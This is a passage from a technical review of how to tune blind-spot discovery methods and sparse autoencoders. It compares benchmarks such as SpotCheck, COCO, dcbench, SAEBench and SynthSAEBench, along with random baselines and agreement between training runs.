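The comparison can't show whether the settings carried over, because too much else changed at once. The photographs are more varied than the drawings, and their blind spots are defined by one or two objects instead of five to seven features. The classifiers probably also had natural, unlabelled blind spots. Plumb and colleagues call their settings for real data "probably sub-optimal" because they could not tune them for each configuration. But they did not report how the scores on COCO changed with the settings, so the best settings there, and therefore the regret, are unknown.

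The missing experiment is to repeat the four sweeps on a separate set of COCO classifiers, whose induced blind spots are known, and measure how much better the best values do than those chosen on SpotCheck. If w = 0.025 were also best on COCO, the choice of w would not explain any of PlaneSpot's fall from 0.88 to 0.48.

Plumb and colleagues did make one such comparison, for a different design choice. They ran PlaneSpot with three ways of compressing activations to two dimensions: PCA, t-SNE (a method that tries to keep similar points close together) and scvis (a related method from cell biology). On 50 synthetic configurations, the discovery rates were 0.70, 0.86 and 0.85. On COCO they were 0.33, 0.48 and 0.48. Choosing t-SNE based on the synthetic images would therefore also have given the joint-highest rate on the photographs, although that rate was little more than half as high. This is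 good evidence that a choice can transfer even when the level of performance does not, but it covers only three options. The paper reports the effect of the number of dimensions only for synthetic images, where scvis's discovery rate fell from 0.86 with four dimensions to 0.53 with sixteen.

The choice of image vectors may transfer less well. When Plumb and colleagues replaced CLIP with the classifier's own activations in Domino, its discovery rate on synthetic images rose from 0.64 to 0.80, about the same as Spotlight's, so anyone tuning on SpotCheck would have dropped CLIP. They suspect that CLIP is better suited to photographs, which resemble the images it was trained on, and that this partly explains why Domino overtook Spotlight on COCO. But they report the replacement only for synthetic images, so they have not shown that CLIP helps Domino on photographs.

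Other benchmarks rank the methods differently again. Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, tested Spotlight, Domino and PlaneSpot on dcbench, a collection of 886 classifiers with known blind spots in photographs. They measured what share of the top ten images in the discovered group belonged to the true blind spot. PlaneSpot came last for all three kinds of blind spot, with 18% to 29%, compared with 36% to 53% for Domino. One possible reason is that the earlier benchmark work gave each classifier a single blind spot. On COCO, too, Domino did better than PlaneSpot when a classifier had one broad blind spot, while PlaneSpot did better when there were several. Using a benchmark to choose between these methods therefore requires guessing how many blind spots the target classifier has. The available benchmarks also mainly cover the classification of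 whole images and simple misleading correlations, as *GH-ESD* (2025) notes.

### What people concluded from the groups

A discovery rate measures overlap between sets of images, but users need a correct description of where their classifier fails. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested whether 15 computer science students could write such descriptions. They trained a classifier on COCO without inducing any blind spots, so its errors were natural. They produced 60 groups of images: 20 from Domino, 20 from PlaneSpot and 20 made of randomly chosen errors. Three participants looked at each group and described where the classifier seemed to do badly.

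To check a description such as "broccoli on pizza", the researchers retrieved images that matched it and measured the classifier's accuracy on them. They counted the description as correct if accuracy was more than 20 percentage points lower than on images of the object in general. They found enough matching images to check 136 of the 180 descriptions. Among these, the proportion correct was 35% for random errors, 49% for PlaneSpot and 73% for Domino. Only Domino's advantage over random errors was statistically significant.

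Johnson and colleagues ran Domino with γ = 10 and PlaneSpot with w = 0.025, the values that had done best on SpotCheck. About half of the checked descriptions from PlaneSpot were wrong. The study tested no other values on the same task, so regret can't be calculated, but the results show that a setting that is nearly perfect on synthetic images can still mislead people about natural errors.

It also casts doubt on choosing settings without labels by keeping the value whose groups look most coherent. Participants said that about 13 of the 20 images they saw in an average Domino or PlaneSpot group fitted their description, compared with about 9 for random errors. But the number of fitting images did not predict whether a description was correct. When at least 15 images fitted, 60% of the descriptions were correct, almost the same as the 61% for the two methods overall.

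This is probably because the methods select for errors. Suppose a classifier recognises 90% of zebras next to people. If a method returns only the other 10%, the group is coherent, but a user will wrongly conclude that the classifier fails on all zebras next to people. A user can catch this mistake by collecting new images that fit the description and testing the classifier on them, which requires far fewer labels than annotating a whole data set.

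Participants also disagreed about what they saw. All three gave equivalent descriptions for only a quarter of the Domino and PlaneSpot groups, and all three descriptions differed for 30%. The overall share of correct descriptions ranged from 37% to 68% depending on how the researchers retrieved images and calculated the accuracy gap, though it was always highest for Domino and lowest for random errors.

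### Tuning without known blind spots

Plumb and colleagues say that finding a practical way to tune these methods without known blind spots is an open problem. PlaneSpot already sets its number of clusters by a label-free rule, the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards a good fit and penalises extra clusters. This rule may choose too few clusters. Of the images in blind spots that PlaneSpot missed, 57% were in groups that merged several blind spots. In eight of the ten configurations with the most merging, the blind spots were clearly separate in the two-dimensional map, so the clustering did not use information that the map contained.

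Yu and colleagues propose a label-free measure of coherence called manifold compactness. They link each image to its nearest neighbours according to a pretrained network, then count how many of these links stay within a group, divided by the group's size. On dcbench, this measure usually ranked the methods in the same order as the labels did. Their own method searches for the group that maximises

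$$\sum_i w_i l_i + \lambda \sum_{i,j} w_i w_j q_{ij},$$

where wᵢ says how far image i is in the group, lᵢ is the classifier's loss on it, and q_ij is 1 if image j is among the nearest neighbours of image i and 0 otherwise. A limit on the group's size keeps the search from including everything. Yu and colleagues choose λ by looking for the highest compactness, and set the size limit from experience.

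This rule has a weakness similar to that of reconstruction error. In an exact solution, raising λ can never lower the group's compactness on the images used for the search, so compactness alone favours the largest λ in the range. Preventing this requires measuring compactness on separate images or setting a minimum error rate for the group. Johnson and colleagues' results also suggest that even a very coherent group may not represent a real blind spot, though they measured coherence by human judgement, not compactness.

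In *CB-SLICE*, Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) study classifiers that first predict human-named concepts and then use them to predict the class. Their method clusters a classifier's errors by those concept predictions. To choose the number of groups, they suggest increasing it until the clustering loss levels off. On images of paired digits, the loss levelled off at about five to ten groups, as did the scores based on known blind spots. They show this on only one simple data set, and their method, unlike the others, needs concept annotations.

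In the same paper, Konforti and colleagues choose the number of groups for Domino, Spotlight and two other methods using the silhouette score, which is higher when clusters are compact and well separated. With this rule, on every data set, an average of at most a quarter of the top ten images in Spotlight's best-matching groups came from the true blind spot. They suggest this is because high loss does not distinguish well between kinds of failure. The selection rule may also contribute, because compact clusters need not be the ones that contain the errors. Without results for other numbers of groups, readers cannot tell how much each factor matters.

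Known blind spots are still useful for testing such rules, as long as researchers don't use them to choose the settings. *Fisher-Glass Learning* (2026) follows this procedure in a search for hidden groups of images. It fixes its selections before the test and withholds the background and group labels until the held-out evaluation is over.

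## Whether sparse-autoencoder benchmarks can guide the choice of settings

Researchers can tune SAEs, much as they tune blind-spot discovery methods, on real data with partial answers or synthetic data with complete ones. SAEBench scores SAEs trained on real language models, mostly by their results on labelled tasks. SynthSAEBench scores SAEs trained on synthetic activations by how well they match the known features. Either benchmark can guide the choice of L0 or width only if its scores vary more with the setting than by chance, and if the best-scoring setting also suits the user's own model and text.

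### The scores in SAEBench

Most earlier work judged SAEs by unsupervised measures whose practical relevance was unclear, as Karvonen, Rager and colleagues noted when they introduced *SAEBench* (2025). In May 2026, Chanin, a co-author of SAEBench, published an audit of six of the benchmark's scores.

Sparse probing uses five labelled data sets by default. A newer version, sae-probes, uses 113 and tunes its classifier's regularisation by cross-validation. In automated interpretation, one language model describes a latent from the texts that activate it most, and another uses the description to predict which other texts will activate the latent.

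The remaining three scores depend on editing latents. According to Neuronpedia's *SAEBench* page, the tester for RAVEL copies some latent values from "Tokyo" to "Paris" and lets the model complete sentences about Paris. The score averages how often the targeted fact changes (Paris is now in Japan) and how often other facts stay the same (people there still speak French).

Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a deliberately biased classifier. It learns to recognise doctors from texts in which, for example, every doctor is a man and everyone else is a woman, so it can rely on gender. The tester switches off the N latents most associated with gender and measures accuracy A on balanced texts:

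$$\mathrm{SCR} = \frac{A_{\mathrm{after}} - A_{\mathrm{biased}}}{A_{\mathrm{unbiased}} - A_{\mathrm{biased}}}.$$

In an invented example, if the biased classifier is 60% accurate, one trained on balanced texts is 90% accurate, and the edited one is 75% accurate, SCR is 0.5.

Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) uses one classifier for each of several related classes, such as four professions. The tester switches off the N latents whose removal most harms one classifier, then subtracts the other classifiers' average drop in accuracy from that classifier's drop. N is usually 10 for both SCR and TPP.

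### Known features in SynthSAEBench

SynthSAEBench's standard model has 16,384 features and a true L0 of 34. The probability that a feature is present ranges from 40% for the most common to 0.05% for the rarest. The model groups 10,880 of the features into 128 trees. Within a tree, a feature such as "dog" can be present only if its parent "animal" is present and its siblings are absent. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend SAEs with only 4,096 latents, because they expect any SAE trained on a language model to have fewer latents than the model has features.

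Two scores compare an SAE with the truth. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) pairs latents with features one to one, so that the directions in each pair are as similar as possible overall. For latent directions wⱼ and feature directions dᵢ, it is the average similarity of the pairs:

$$\mathrm{MCC} = \frac{1}{4096}\sum_{(i,j)\ \mathrm{paired}} |w_j^{\top} d_i|.$$

The F1 score measures how well each latent detects its closest feature, so it reflects both the gain in recall and the loss of precision as L0 rises. MCC is computed only from directions, so it does not directly penalise the extra false positives.

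The two scores can therefore favour different settings. Chanin trained 35 SAEs on the standard model, using five designs at seven L0 values each. For four designs, F1 fell steadily as L0 rose from 15 to 45, and for Matryoshka SAEs it peaked at about 25 to 30. MCC rose gently or levelled off. To choose an L0, even someone who knows every true feature has to decide whether correct directions or accurate detection matters more.

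### How much the scores vary by chance

Chanin ran each SAEBench evaluation five times on a public SAE with about 65,000 latents, trained on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b. Only the evaluation's seed changed, so any spread in the scores comes from the evaluation itself. If its standard deviation is s, two SAEs evaluated once each have to differ by at least

$$t_{0.025,\,4}\; s\sqrt{2} \approx 3.93\,s$$

before the difference is significant at the 5% level. The factor t takes account of having only five runs from which to estimate s.

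| Score | Average | Standard deviation | Minimum reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, 5 latents | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Sparse probing, 5 latents | 0.852 | 0.003 | 0.012 |
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| Automated interpretation | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| RAVEL | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| SCR, N = 10 | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| SCR, N = 500 | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |
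| TPP, N = 50 | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

The probing scores, automated interpretation and RAVEL are precise enough to detect fairly small differences, but TPP is not. At the usual N of 10, TPP has an average score of 0.025 and a standard deviation of 0.010, so the smallest difference it can reliably detect is about 0.04, which is larger than the average score.

These thresholds are too low for comparing settings because they leave out variation between training seeds. When Korznikov and colleagues trained BatchTopK SAEs on the same layer with three seeds, the score for sparse probing with one latent had a standard deviation of 0.026, almost three times the figure in the table. Their SAEs differ from the public one in design and width, so the comparison is rough.

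### Do the scores agree with known features?

A score can be precise and still measure the wrong thing. Chanin built synthetic versions of sparse probing, SCR and TPP and ran them on the 35 SAEs from SynthSAEBench. He checked whether the SAEs with higher scores also had higher MCC or F1, using a rank correlation that is 1 if the two orders match and −1 if they are reversed. Automated interpretation needs real text and RAVEL needs a real language model, so he could not test either this way.

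| Score | Correlation with MCC | Correlation with F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing of single features, 16 latents | 0.49 | −0.22 |
| Sparse probing of combined features, 16 latents | 0.87 | 0.51 |
| TPP, N = 10 | −0.03 | −0.69 |
| SCR, N = 10 | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| SCR, N = 500 | −0.64 | −0.42 |

All rows concern features common enough that an SAE with 4,096 latents might be expected to learn them. TPP has almost no relation to MCC and tends to give higher scores to SAEs with low F1. SCR ranks SAEs reasonably well at N = 10, although an artificial SAE built from the true features still scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained ones. At N = 500, better SAEs tend to get lower SCR scores.

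Sparse probing does best, though it agrees with MCC more than with F1. Chanin attributes the closer agreement with MCC to the classifier setting its own threshold for each latent, so that a latent that is active too often is not penalised. This matters for choosing L0 because a high L0 mainly reduces precision in SynthSAEBench. The probing results for Gemma and Llama, which peaked near an L0 of 200, may therefore favour a higher L0 than the one at which individual latents detect features best.

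Sparse probing of single features is also too easy a test to separate good SAEs. With 16 latents, nearly every trained SAE scored over 99% accuracy, although their MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

The correlations pool all five designs and all seven L0 values. A score could rank the designs well and still pick a poor L0 within each design, so a high pooled correlation only partly supports using the score to tune L0.

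### Large differences and small ones

Chanin also trained SAEs on Gemma and scored them repeatedly during training. One group had four very different SAEs, with BatchTopK and Matryoshka designs each trained at an L0 of 50 and of 100. For each score, he divided the spread between the SAEs by the fluctuation within each training run. This ratio was 14.2 for reconstruction error, 5.4 to 6.6 for sae-probes, 2.8 to 4.2 for sparse probing and 1.8 for automated interpretation. The different scores ranked the SAEs in moderately similar orders, with an average rank correlation of 0.44.

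With N at 50 or more, TPP fell during training for all four SAEs. SCR fell even at N = 10 for both BatchTopK SAEs, so a researcher using it to choose the training length would have stopped early. Chanin counts these declines as a failure of the scores because he assumes that training improves an SAE. That assumption is plausible but not certain, since Huang and colleagues found that longer training made rare latents less stable under paraphrase. The synthetic features provide stronger evidence against these scores.

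The other group is closer to ordinary tuning. It contained four variants of one Matryoshka design, which differed only in how many smaller dictionaries, from one to four, the SAE had to reconstruct from at each training step. Chanin trained each variant with three seeds and split the variance of each score into three parts:

$$\text{variant share} = \frac{V_{\mathrm{variant}}}{V_{\mathrm{variant}} + V_{\mathrm{seed}} + V_{\mathrm{checkpoint}}}.$$

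V_variant is the variance between the averages of the four variants, V_seed is the variance between training seeds, and V_checkpoint is the variance between measurements within one run. In simulations with pure noise, the variant share exceeded 0.20 in fewer than one in a thousand trials.

Only seven of the 34 scores passed that threshold. Three measure reconstruction, and one measures the share of latents that ever become active. The other three are sae-probes with one latent (0.27), sae-probes with five (0.25) and RAVEL (0.25). For ordinary sparse probing with one latent, the variant accounted for 5% of the variance and the training seed for 71%.

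On nine of the 34 scores, including SCR and TPP at N = 10, each of the three seeds gave a different winner. That is fewer than the 13 or so expected if every winner were random, since three seeds would then pick three different variants 38% of the time. Chanin presents the count as an illustration and bases his conclusion on the variance shares. With three seeds, those are also rough estimates, and V_checkpoint includes some real improvement during training, which lowers the variant share.

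The variants may also be nearly equal in quality, in which case a benchmark cannot separate them, but the user loses little by choosing the wrong one. They are not identical, though, since ranking them by reconstruction error gave the same order for every seed. The variant with one smaller dictionary was best on that measure, whereas the variant with two was best on sae-probes with five latents, also for every seed. A researcher with the computing power to repeat the experiment would still have to decide which measure to follow.

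### The scores have settings of their own

SCR's correlation with MCC depends on the settings of the evaluation itself. Raising the number of latents N from 10 to 500 turned the correlation from positive to negative. Even a less visible setting, the batch size used to train SCR's classifier, lowered the correlation from 0.79 at the default of 16 to 0.54 at 64, measured with a single seed. For sparse probing, the rankings of the four Matryoshka variants with one latent and with ten had a correlation of −0.4.

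The choice of test data can also change a score more than most tuning would. When Chanin used only one of SCR's two data sets to save time, the score of one public SAE at N = 10 fell from 0.287 to 0.208. Scores from two papers are therefore comparable only if both used the same benchmark configuration.

Chanin's tables also let readers compare two public SAEs for the same layer of Gemma, one with about 16,000 latents and the other with about 65,000. Each figure is an average over five evaluations.

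| Score | 16,000 latents | 65,000 latents |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 5 latents | **0.871** | 0.852 |
| sae-probes, 5 latents | **0.806** | 0.800 |
| Automated interpretation | 0.820 | **0.839** |
| RAVEL | 0.696 | **0.706** |
| SCR, N = 10 | **0.287** | 0.174 |
| SCR, N = 500 | 0.302 | **0.351** |

The narrower SAE does better on both probing scores, while the wider one does better on automated interpretation and RAVEL. Which does better on SCR depends on N. Evaluation noise is too small to explain most of these gaps, but the training seed might explain them, since there is only one SAE of each width. If the disagreement is real, users cannot choose a best width from SAEBench until they decide which score reflects their intended use.

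### What random baselines score

Korznikov and colleagues asked in February 2026 how much of a score depends on what the SAE has learned. They trained ordinary SAEs and three restricted versions on the same data with the same settings. In the frozen-decoder version, the latents' directions are random and never change. In the soft-frozen version, each direction may move but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. In the frozen-encoder version, the weights that determine when each latent responds are random, and the SAE learns only its activation thresholds and decoder.

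The experiments covered two layers of Gemma-2-2B and one of Llama-3-8B. The table gives averages over three seeds for BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma's layer 12, with an L0 of 160 and 73,728 latents.

| Version | Variance explained | Probing, 1 latent | Probing, 5 latents | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
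| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

On automated interpretation, the soft-frozen version scored 0.88 and the fully trained one 0.90, each in a single run. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the baselines match trained SAEs, so a good score does not prove that an SAE has found meaningful features.

The conclusion about proof is sound, but "match" is too strong. The trained SAE is compared with the best baseline on each score, and no single baseline does well on all of them. The frozen decoder comes close on probing but falls far behind on RAVEL, and the soft-frozen decoder does the reverse. Across all the experiments, the trained SAE was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing with one latent and in 20 of 30 on RAVEL. With three seeds per version, the remaining comparisons may have had too little data to detect a difference.

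The baselines are also less random than their names suggest. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to some perpendicular direction, so training can still change it considerably in a space of 2,304 dimensions. Korznikov and colleagues also tried a stricter limit of 0.95, and the RAVEL score fell only to 0.681, so this learning explains only part of their result.

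Freezing the decoder is a weak test of probing in particular, because probing never uses the decoder. Chanin showed this by shuffling the decoder directions of a public SAE, so that each latent was active on the same inputs as before but added the wrong direction to the reconstruction. The score for sparse probing with five latents hardly changed (0.858 before, 0.857 after), while RAVEL fell from 0.697 to 0.290. He also gave the SAE random weights throughout and adjusted its threshold to keep the same L0. The sparse probing score then fell to 0.744, so training does raise it, although a random SAE already scores high.

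Neuronpedia's page also reports that SAEs generally score much higher when trained on trained language models than on randomly initialised ones. This is evidence that the scores depend on structure in the language model, but it does not establish that an SAE has divided that structure into the right latents.

The main lesson for tuning is to compare each setting with its own baseline because, as Korznikov and colleagues point out, some of an SAE's tens of thousands of latents will match a labelled concept by chance. If doubling the width raised probing accuracy by 0.02 for both the trained SAE and a frozen baseline, the improvement would probably come from having more latents to pick from. The gap between an SAE and its baseline can also vary with L0. On probing, the frozen decoder was 0.03 behind the trained SAE at an L0 of 160 but level with it at 225, though the comparison at 225 used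 only one seed. The study used one width per language model, so how the gap changes with width remains unknown.

### From synthetic activations to language models

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso claim that results on SynthSAEBench transfer to language models, because the benchmark reproduces five known patterns. For example, Matryoshka SAEs learn good latents but reconstruct poorly, precision trades off against recall, and BatchTopK and JumpReLU perform nearly equally.

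This is good evidence that the synthetic model captures something real about SAE designs. The patterns also held up fairly well when the researchers varied the overlap between features, their correlations, their frequency and the depth of the trees. But each pattern is a ranking of methods or the direction of an effect, which does not show which value of a setting is best. In these variations, the researchers also kept L0 at 25, or scaled it in proportion when they changed the features' frequency, so they did not test whether the best L0 changes.

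Some settings clearly do not carry over from synthetic data to language models. The synthetic-data paper describes an L0 of 25 as good for most designs on its standard model, whereas the probing results on Gemma and Llama peaked at an L0 near 200. The paper also changes several JumpReLU settings from the values SAEBench uses on language models, because other values worked better on synthetic data. Settings chosen on synthetic activations may well need similar changes before they are used on language models.

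Even rankings of designs depend on how researchers use the benchmark. When Korznikov and colleagues ran SynthSAEBench with the settings from their own synthetic experiment, TopK matched the true features best and Matryoshka matched them worst. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had found Matryoshka best among the designs they tested, but they did not test TopK. Korznikov and colleagues also used a different measure of similarity and L0 values of 20 and 100, so the results don't strictly contradict each other. They report that TopK's advantage on synthetic data disappears on Gemma, where its frozen versions are again competitive. The Gemma result is weaker evidence than it looks, because it relies on the same scores that they consider unable to identify correct latents.

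Chanin and Garriga-Alonso present SynthSAEBench as a minimum test, so their case for it does not depend on finding the best settings. SAEs assume that features are linear directions, and the benchmark makes this true by construction, so an SAE that fails there is unlikely to work on a real model. The test takes only 15 to 20 minutes per SAE, and its scores barely vary between seeds. This is a strong argument for using it to find out why a design fails, but a slightly weaker one for rejecting a design, since the synthetic model could be harder than a real one in other ways, such as how much its features overlap. They acknowledge that they do not know how to set the overlap, the correlations or the number of features realistically, and say the benchmark should complement tests on language models, not replace them.

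They propose developing SAEs on synthetic data and then confirming the promising ones on SAEBench. The audit suggests that this can work for large changes. Small changes are harder to confirm, because most SAEBench scores could not separate the four Matryoshka variants.

The benchmark's creators have also raised the risk of tuning too closely to it. *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs* describes how Claude, Anthropic's language model, searched for changes that improve an SAE's results on SynthSAEBench. The post warns that nobody has yet verified how well the improvements transfer to language models. A commenter suggests creating several versions of the synthetic model and checking whether the best settings for one also suit the others. The reply welcomes the idea and says that many of the high scores probably come from over-optimising for one synthetic model.

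That experiment would measure regret directly, because the true features are known in every version. The audit contains a hint of what the result might be. On a version in which every feature was half as common, MCC changed direction as L0 increased, whereas on the standard model it had risen or levelled off. Chanin trained only five SAEs on that version, too few to locate the best L0 with any confidence.

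## Agreement between training runs as a substitute for labels

A user without labels can train the same method on the target data several times, changing only the random seed, and check whether the runs find the same concepts. If they do, the concepts probably come from the data and the method, not from chance. The user can then choose the setting whose runs agree most instead of transferring one from an annotated benchmark, though this requires several runs per setting. This approach works only if runs that agree with one another also tend to find the correct concepts.

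### Unsupervised disentanglement ranking

In *Unsupervised Model Selection for Variational Disentangled Representation Learning*, Duan, Matthey and colleagues (2019) turned this idea into a procedure for disentangling autoencoders called unsupervised disentanglement ranking (UDR). They assume that disentangled representations are all alike, while entangled ones differ from each other.

Duan and colleagues expect disentangled codes to agree between training runs and entangled codes to differ. This seems to contradict the theorem of Locatello and colleagues, since a rotated code can fit the data as well as the correct one, but Duan and colleagues rely on an analysis by Rolinek and colleagues (2019) of how VAEs behave in practice. The pressure towards independent code dimensions makes the decoder act locally like PCA, which separates factors by how much they change the image. Moving an object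 usually changes more pixels than resizing it, so position and size should end up in separate dimensions in every run. Nothing fixes the rotation of an entangled code, so it should differ between seeds. The argument is weaker for two factors that change the image equally, because PCA has no unique axes for them.

The procedure has four steps:

1. For each setting, train several models that differ only in seed.
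2. Pair each model with a number of others that have the same setting.
3. Run the same images through both models in a pair, match their code dimensions, and score the agreement.
4. Give each model the median of its scores, and choose the setting whose models typically score highest.

Two good runs may store position in different dimensions or with opposite signs. In the third step, UDR therefore compares every dimension a of one model with every dimension b of the other and takes the absolute value of their similarity, R_ab. It then calculates

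$$\mathrm{UDR} = \frac{1}{d_A + d_B}\left[\sum_b \frac{(\max_a R_{ab})^2}{\sum_a R_{ab}} + \sum_a \frac{(\max_b R_{ab})^2}{\sum_b R_{ab}}\right].$$

The outer sums include only dimensions that carry information about the image, and d_A and d_B are the numbers of such dimensions in the two models. The score is high when each dimension has exactly one close counterpart. For example, a dimension with a similarity of 0.9 to one counterpart and 0 to the rest would add 0.9 to the sum, while a dimension with a similarity of 0.5 to each of two counterparts would add only 0.25.

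### How closely the ranking follows labelled scores

Duan and colleagues tested UDR on 5,400 models, covering six methods at six settings each, with 50 seeds per setting, on three data sets. For dSprites and Shapes3D, they reused models and label-based scores from Locatello and colleagues, so they could compare UDR with four label-based metrics on 3,600 models. UDR's rank correlation with these metrics averaged 0.54. The metrics' correlation with one another averaged 0.67, so UDR was not much worse than a label-based metric at predicting the others. For Cars3D, whose labels they considered too poor for these metrics, they inspected generated images and judged that highly ranked models looked disentangled and low-ranked ones did not.

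UDR does not need 50 seeds per setting. For β-VAEs on dSprites, its correlation with the BetaVAE score was 0.51 with five comparisons per model and 0.61 with 45. Low UDR scores across a whole search can also indicate that the search has failed. No FactorVAE or DIP-VAE model had a high UDR score on dSprites, which suggests that none of the settings tried for those methods was good there.

These correlations are encouraging for a score that uses no labels, but they measure how well UDR ranks individual models. For the choice of settings, Duan and colleagues compare plots of the scores and conclude that UDR "broadly agrees" with the labelled metrics. They do not report the regret, which is how much a user loses on the labelled metrics by choosing the setting with the highest UDR.

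UDR is also better for choosing a setting than for choosing a single run. A good model gets a low score if the other models trained with the same setting are bad, because it resembles none of them. To choose individual models, Duan and colleagues recommend comparing each one with models from all settings.

UDR replaces the assumption that a setting transfers to new data with the assumption that the link between agreement and quality transfers. The theory gives some reason to expect this for VAEs, but other methods need their own evidence.

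*Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* also chooses settings by agreement, but on a different theoretical basis. Its autoencoders learn from the difference between the activations of two texts. The paper proves that, under certain assumptions, every optimal solution contains the same concepts, apart from their order and scale. One assumption is that the sparsity limit equals the average number of concepts that differ between the texts. If two runs disagree, an assumption must have failed or training must have stopped short of the optimum. Agreement does not prove that the assumptions hold, because a wrong sparsity limit might also lead every run to the same solution.

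The theory also assumes that the user knows how many concepts vary. When the researchers used more latents than this number, the match with labelled concepts fell substantially but steering became more accurate, so the best number of latents was different for recovering concepts and for steering.

### Matching the latents of two SAEs

SAE latents have no natural order, so latent 812 in one run need not correspond to latent 812 in another. Researchers usually compare the latents' directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The following example uses invented similarities between two runs with three latents each.

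| | Run B, latent 1 | Run B, latent 2 | Run B, latent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run A, latent 1 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Run A, latent 2 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Run A, latent 3 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.80 |

One option is to match each latent in run A to its closest counterpart in run B, which gives similarities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.80. With a threshold of 0.7, all three latents have a match, but the first two share the same one.

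The other option is to allow each latent only one partner. The Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. In this example, it pairs latents with the same number. The similarities become 0.95, 0.30 and 0.80, so only two of the three latents have a match, and the average falls from 0.88 to 0.68.

Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, use a stricter rule. They match latents between runs twice, once by encoder direction, which determines when a latent responds, and once by decoder direction, which the latent adds to the reconstruction. A latent counts as shared only if both matchings give it the same partner and both similarities are at least 0.7. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports the fraction of latents shared under this rule, along with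 the average highest similarity and the fraction of latents whose highest similarity exceeds 0.7.

An agreement figure is hard to interpret without its matching rule, because the rule can change the figure a great deal. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* compared SAEs trained on Gemma-2-2B with 5 million and 500 million tokens. For BatchTopK, the encoder and decoder matchings chose the same partner for 67% of latents, but only 2% also passed the similarity threshold.

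### How far SAEs agree across seeds

Paulo and Belrose trained two TopK SAEs with about 32,000 latents on a layer of Pythia-160M, a small open language model. Both used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and differed only in their starting weights, yet they shared only 42% of their latents. SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Even with nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in a typical SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

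Earlier studies of GPT-2 found that over 90% of latents were shared, but they used smaller SAEs with a ReLU design, in which a penalty controls sparsity. Paulo and Belrose also found more agreement for that design than for TopK.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured agreement for each latent separately. They trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents on layer 7 of GPT-2 and, for each latent, counted how many of the other 95 runs had a close counterpart. They call a latent stable if it reappears in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it reappears in at most 5%. They found that 52% of latents were stable and 10% were unstable. Longer training reduced the unstable share, but about 8% of latents were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

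More data also brings SAEs closer together. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, the share of BatchTopK latents that strictly matched the 500-million-token SAE rose from 2% at 5 million tokens to 17% at 25 million and 29% at 50 million. Reconstruction and sparse probing scores were close to their final values at 5 million, so they would not have shown how much the latents still had to change. These comparisons vary the amount of data and do not isolate the effect of the seed. In two of the three example pairs the paper lists, both latents have the same index, which would be unlikely unless the runs started from the same weights.

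Training runs that share starting weights can agree more than independent runs would. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every SAE in its public Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed, so comparisons within that collection may overstate how reproducible its latents are. Studies that vary the seed usually keep the order of the training data fixed, which probably also raises agreement.

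### What disagreement means

Gerasimov and colleagues found that switching off stable latents made reconstruction much worse, whereas switching off four times as many unstable ones had little effect. The unstable latents more often responded to fragments of words, capital letters and punctuation. The researchers also trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. Few latents were stable there, so agreement between runs revealed a failure that automated interpretation missed, since it still gave many of the latents high scores.

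An unstable latent can still be meaningful. One of Paulo and Belrose's SAEs had a latent for abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. Its description predicted its activity with a score of 0.87, but its assigned partner in the second run had a similarity of only 0.10, so a user who kept only shared latents would have discarded it.

Different runs can also learn different individual latents that cover the same region of activation space. Gerasimov and colleagues show this with a synthetic model of 100 features in 32 dimensions, 20 of which lie in a single plane. The other 80 features reappeared in nearly every run, but latents for the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, because each run divided the plane differently. On GPT-2, the unstable latents from different runs also covered similar regions. Some disagreement may therefore come from the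 structure of the data, and changing the settings may not remove it. This makes agreement a poor measure for comparing data sets, but it can still be used to compare settings on the same data.

Training several SAEs for every setting takes a lot of compute, so Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to predict stability from a single run. They trained TopK SAEs with 8,192 latents on Pythia-70m, using three seeds for each value of k. Their best single predictor was crowding, the average similarity between a latent's direction and those of its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. Given one stable and one unstable latent, crowding ranked the stable one higher 82% of the time, while activation frequency did so 61% of the time. Combining crowding with five other easily computed statistics raised accuracy to 87%.

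The researchers had expected crowded latents to be less stable, because there seem to be more ways to divide a crowded region. They suggest that such regions may hold important concepts that every run has to represent. Matched latents also tended to be active on the same tokens, which is evidence that their directions were not similar just by chance.

This predictor cannot yet be relied on to choose settings. It worked almost as well on larger Pythia models, but only with k fixed at 64. A predictor fitted to SAEs trained on 50 million tokens ranked latents correctly only 70% of the time after 1 billion tokens. If its accuracy changes with the settings, a user cannot tell whether higher predicted stability reflects a better setting or a prediction error.

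### When every run makes the same mistake

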